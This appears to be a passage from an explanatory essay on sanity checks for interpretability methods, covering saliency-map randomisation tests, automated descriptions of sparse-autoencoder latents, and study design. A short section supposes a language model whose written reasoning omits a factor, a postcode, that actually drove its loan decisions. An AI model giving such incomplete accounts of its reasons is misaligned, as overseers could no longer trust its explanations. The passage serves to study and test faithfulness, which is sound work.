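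The gradient maps changed, and so did the maps from a method called GradCAM. The maps from guided backpropagation, and from a variant that combines it with GradCAM, stayed the same no matter how much of the network the researchers scrambled. These maps therefore can't help anyone find a fault in what a network has learned, just as the two flat lines can't help with exclusive-or.

Two other methods, integrated gradients and "gradient times input", gave mixed results. Both multiply the image by something calculated from the network. As the network's weights were randomized step by step, the signs of the values became unrelated to the original ones almost at once, so a numerical comparison that included signs showed a complete change. But people usually look at maps that show only the size of each value, and on those the outline of a bird remained visible after many steps. In a picture of a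 digit on a black background, every background pixel is zero and stays zero when multiplied, so the digit will stand out even if the network's contribution is random.

In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until the networks got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. Such a network can only memorise the labels, and on new images it does no better than guessing. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit in each image. An analyst who saw only these maps could easily think the network had recognised the digits by their shape.

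For comparison, the researchers ran an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained model. Its pictures looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps. They also worked out why this happens in a very simple network with one layer of filters, where the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby filters are active, and that pattern changes where the image has an edge. The edges in the map come from the network's architecture and the photograph, and would appear whatever the network had learned.

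People expect a classifier to recognise a bird from the part of the image that shows it, so a map with a crisp outline of the bird looks right to them. Adebayo and colleagues call this a risk of confirmation bias. A study that lets readers choose between displays could therefore favour guided backpropagation because its maps are clean. In Kaur and colleagues' study, people with experience of machine learning rated charts with rearranged labels as no less reasonable than correct ones, which suggests that experience doesn't remove the risk. If designers keep revising a display until readers approve of it, they may make it more persuasive without making it more accurate.

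Asking readers to predict the network's output doesn't fully solve the problem. If the image shows a bird and the network is usually right, readers can answer "bird" without using the map. The questions have to include images that the network gets wrong, where general knowledge leads to the wrong prediction.

### Replies to the randomisation tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, accept that an explanation should depend on the model but think that the choice of images made guided backpropagation look worse than it is. If an image contains only a digit, a trained network's map should highlight the digit, and an untrained network's map may highlight it too because there is nothing else to highlight. The two maps can then agree without any fault in the method.

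They designed new tasks in which a correct map has to look different from an untrained network's. In one, each picture contained a digit and sometimes a shape such as a rectangle. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the shape. In another task, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object in each case, and both its maps and the gradient maps differed from those of an untrained network.

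Yona and Greenfeld's evidence consists mainly of example maps that a reader judges by eye, a practice Adebayo and colleagues had warned against. Judging by eye is less risky here because the researchers knew in advance which object the map should highlight. The earlier result still holds for someone debugging an ordinary classifier of single objects, who will get nearly the same picture from guided backpropagation whether or not the network has learned anything. But the new results show that this doesn't happen with every task, so one failure isn't enough to reject a method for every use.

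Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a different weakness, which is that a useless map can pass. Researchers often compare the maps from before and after scrambling with a measure of structural similarity. One factor in it is

(2*σ*_AB + *C*) / (*σ*_A² + *σ*_B² + *C*),

where *σ*_A² and *σ*_B² are the variances of the two maps in a small patch, *σ*_AB is their covariance, and *C* is a small constant. For two identical maps, this factor equals one. For two maps of unrelated random noise, the covariance is about zero, so the factor is close to zero too, and a low similarity counts as a good result. A program that ignored the network and drew fresh noise every time would get nearly the best possible score. Running it twice on the same network would expose it, because the picture would change although the model hadn't.

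Binder and colleagues also argue that a good map shouldn't change completely when only the top layers of a network are randomized. The lower layers are unchanged, and if they don't respond to a patch of lake or grass, the layers above them can't respond to it either. In some architectures, each layer's input also bypasses the layer and rejoins the signal after it. When the researchers scrambled a single layer of one such network, ResNet-34, its outputs remained clearly correlated with the originals. A faithful explanation should change very little if the network's function is nearly the same.

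Binder and colleagues compared the randomisation test with another check of fidelity, in which a program covers the regions that a map marks as important and measures how the prediction changes. Guided backpropagation did much better than the gradient map in this check, the reverse of their order in the randomisation test. They conclude that researchers shouldn't use randomisation alone to rank methods.

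*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) still uses two of these tests, scrambling the weights in ten randomly chosen layers and, separately, shuffling the pixels of the images. Given Binder and colleagues' objection, such studies could also report how much the network's outputs changed when its weights did, because an unchanged explanation is a bad sign only if the function the network computes has changed.

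*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reran the tests and noted that the results also depend on how the researcher draws the random weights. Among the eight image methods it compared, all those that leave the gradients unmodified were sensitive to randomisation. Guided backpropagation modifies the gradients.

### Readable descriptions of an untrained network

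Researchers who study language models have a similar problem with descriptions in words. They often use a *sparse autoencoder*, a small extra network that learns to rewrite the activity in one layer as a combination of many components, only a few of which are active at any time. They hope that each component, called a *latent*, stands for something a person can name.

Researchers automate the naming of latents because there are tens of thousands of them. A language model writes a short description of each latent, such as "expressions about future deadlines", based on the passages in which it is most active. A language model then uses only this description to predict which other passages activate the latent. A score of 0.5 usually means guessing, and 1 means perfect prediction. The scores are used as a stand-in for human judgements, although the reader in these tests is a language model.

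In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with versions that had random weights, and trained separate autoencoders on all of them. In a control, they gave every occurrence of a word a new random code, so the network received no consistent input for any word.

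The control scored near chance, as it should. The untrained networks scored much closer to the trained ones, and for the largest model the results overlapped. The gap was wider for smaller models, and Heap and colleagues note earlier studies in which similar measures separated trained from random networks, one using single-layer networks and another using chess games. So the problem isn't universal, but a high score alone doesn't show that a latent reflects anything the network learned.

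These descriptions can be correct, since a latent in an untrained network may really be active on the particular word its description names. Language already has structure, in that most words are absent from most passages, and Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network may preserve or even amplify this structure. A clear and correct description therefore does not show that training taught the network a concept.

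Trained and random networks did differ on another measure, which was how widely each latent's activity was spread over different words. In trained networks, the spread increased in later layers, which fits the idea that those layers represent more abstract concepts, while latents in random networks generally stayed tied to one or a few words. Heap and colleagues treat this as a preliminary measure of abstractness and stress that they don't claim autoencoders find nothing of value in trained models.

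*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reversed the comparison by using trained language models and making part of the autoencoder random. In the mildest version, each latent's direction could move during training but had to stay close to its random starting point.

| Measure | Fully trained autoencoder | Directions kept near random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the layer's activity | 0.85 | 0.79 |
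| Score of the descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Directions kept "near random" can still change a good deal, however. The researchers required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction, which allows up to 36% of a direction's squared length to be new. When they fixed the directions completely, reconstruction fell to 0.58 and the score for changing facts fell to about 0.6. Training the directions therefore helps, but the descriptions are a poor way to detect how much.

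Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features to check whether the autoencoders found them. In the more realistic of two versions, three of the four designs reproduced 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most common. The fourth design recovered 43%. This kind of test is valuable because the right answer is known, but the artificial features were all independent of one another, which the researchers acknowledge is unlikely in a real network.

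Researchers still use scores for descriptions as evidence of interpretability. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses them to compare a language model, built so that few neurons are active at once, with ordinary dense models. The sparse model scored 0.866. A dense model of the same width scored 0.667 and one with the same prediction error scored 0.605, so neither width nor prediction error explains the difference. Scoring the sparse design with random weights would show how much of the 0.866 comes from training and how much from having few active neurons.

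### Reasons written in words

A language model can also write out its reasoning along with an answer. This text is a display, since people read it to find out why the model gave that answer. It may be the easiest display to read, because it requires no training. But the text could be clear, sensible and persuasive and still leave out what affected the answer.

Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess loan applications, and it rejects one with the explanation that the applicant's debts are too high. A loan officer finds this clear and agrees with it. To test whether the explanation is complete, a researcher could resubmit many applications with only the postcode changed. If the decisions often change but the explanations never mention the postcode, the explanations omit something that affected the decisions, even if each one sounds reasonable.

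The opposite test, removing a stated reason to see if the answer changes, is harder to interpret. When both sensors are on at two of the alarm's doors, switching off one sensor doesn't silence the alarm, even though the pair at that door was enough to set it off. Similarly, an applicant with high debts and no job might be rejected even without the debts, but an explanation that cited the debts would still have given a genuine reason.

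When the model writes its reasoning before its answer, the reasoning can affect the answer, because the model uses everything written so far to choose the next word. The researcher can test for this by editing the reasoning halfway through and letting the model continue. If the answer changes to follow the edit, the reasoning affected it. But something the reasoning doesn't mention, such as the postcode, may still have influenced which reasons the model wrote.

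A researcher could also run a comparison like the one with the edge detector by giving a second language model the application and the first model's decision, but not its reasoning, and asking for an explanation. The second model has no access to what happened inside the first. If officers find its explanations just as convincing as the originals, then their confidence in the originals is not evidence that those explanations describe how the first model reached its decision.

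### One model as a sample

Even a display that expresses a model completely may win only with that model, as the display of coefficients did in the apartment experiments.

A claim about displays can cover one trained model, a learning algorithm with particular settings, or the algorithm in general. If the bank has tested two drawings of this year's tree, it has learned only which drawing suits that tree. To find out which drawing suits the trees the same program will produce every year, it has to test both on several trees, trained with the same settings on different samples of applicants. For a claim about tree-learning algorithms in general, it also has to vary the settings, because a drawing that works for trees three levels deep may not fit on the page at ten.

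More readers can't make up for too few models. Suppose each reader uses both displays of one model, and the researcher records the difference between her two scores. If the true difference varies between models with a standard deviation of *τ*, and individual readers vary around it with a standard deviation of *σ*, then with *m* models and *N* readers in total the standard error of the average difference is

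√(*τ*²/*m* + *σ*²/*N*).

If *τ* is 6 percentage points, *σ* is 30 and *N* is 1,000, the standard error with one model is about 6.1 points. Nearly all of that comes from the choice of model, so another thousand readers would hardly reduce it. Spreading the original thousand readers over ten models would reduce it to about 2.1 points. A study of a single model also can't estimate *τ*, so the researcher wouldn't know how uncertain her result was.

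McTavish and colleagues found that decision trees computing many different functions can have nearly the best score. A researcher whose program returned a tree for another of these functions might find that a different display works best.

The fidelity of a display can also vary between models. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) applied randomisation tests to two explanation methods, CRAFT and GradCAM, on three image networks at different stages of training. CRAFT's explanations became less sensitive to scrambled weights as two of the networks grew more accurate, while the third network showed no clear trend. Someone who checked CRAFT early in training could therefore be too confident in it later. GradCAM's scores were always close to zero, normally an excellent result, but the paper attributes them to a fault in the measure and advises against using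 that measure for GradCAM.

### Checks to add to a comparison of displays

Comparing displays of a single model is still the right study for a bank that has chosen its model and wants to print it well, provided that each display expresses everything the officers need. The comparison can also reveal confusing labels, crowded layouts and charts that people misread. To draw broader conclusions, the bank has to add something to the study.

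| What the bank wants to know | What to add |
|---|---|
| Whether the display depends on the model | Draw it for a second model with different predictions |
| Whether it changes for irrelevant reasons | Redraw it with another sample of cases, another random seed or other colours |
| Whether it omits something important | Compare readers' predictions with the model's on new cases, including unusual ones and the model's mistakes |
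| Whether readers are only persuaded | Ask questions whose answers differ between the two models |
| Whether it would win with other models | Repeat the test with several models from each learning system, as in a design that crosses models with displays |

The first two checks need only a computer, so the bank can run them before it recruits anyone and drop displays that fail. The other checks need readers. To test persuasion, for example, the bank could show an officer one display and two lists of decisions, one from its own model and one from the other model, and ask which list belongs with the display. Guessing would be right half the time, so if 100 officers each try this once and at least 61 are right, chance is an unlikely explanation.

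The value of these checks depends on the second model. If the guard compares the alarm's six plots with those of an alarm that never sounds, the plots look completely different and pass easily. They fail only when she compares them with the plots of the rewired alarm, which has the same number of rules and sounds just as often. A network with random weights is more like the alarm that never sounds, because it differs from the trained network in almost every way. Failing such an easy test therefore counts heavily against guided backpropagation's images, while the gradient map's success shows only that the map depends on the network somehow. A stricter test would use two networks that both classify well but rely on different parts of the image, as Yona and Greenfeld did with their digits and shapes.
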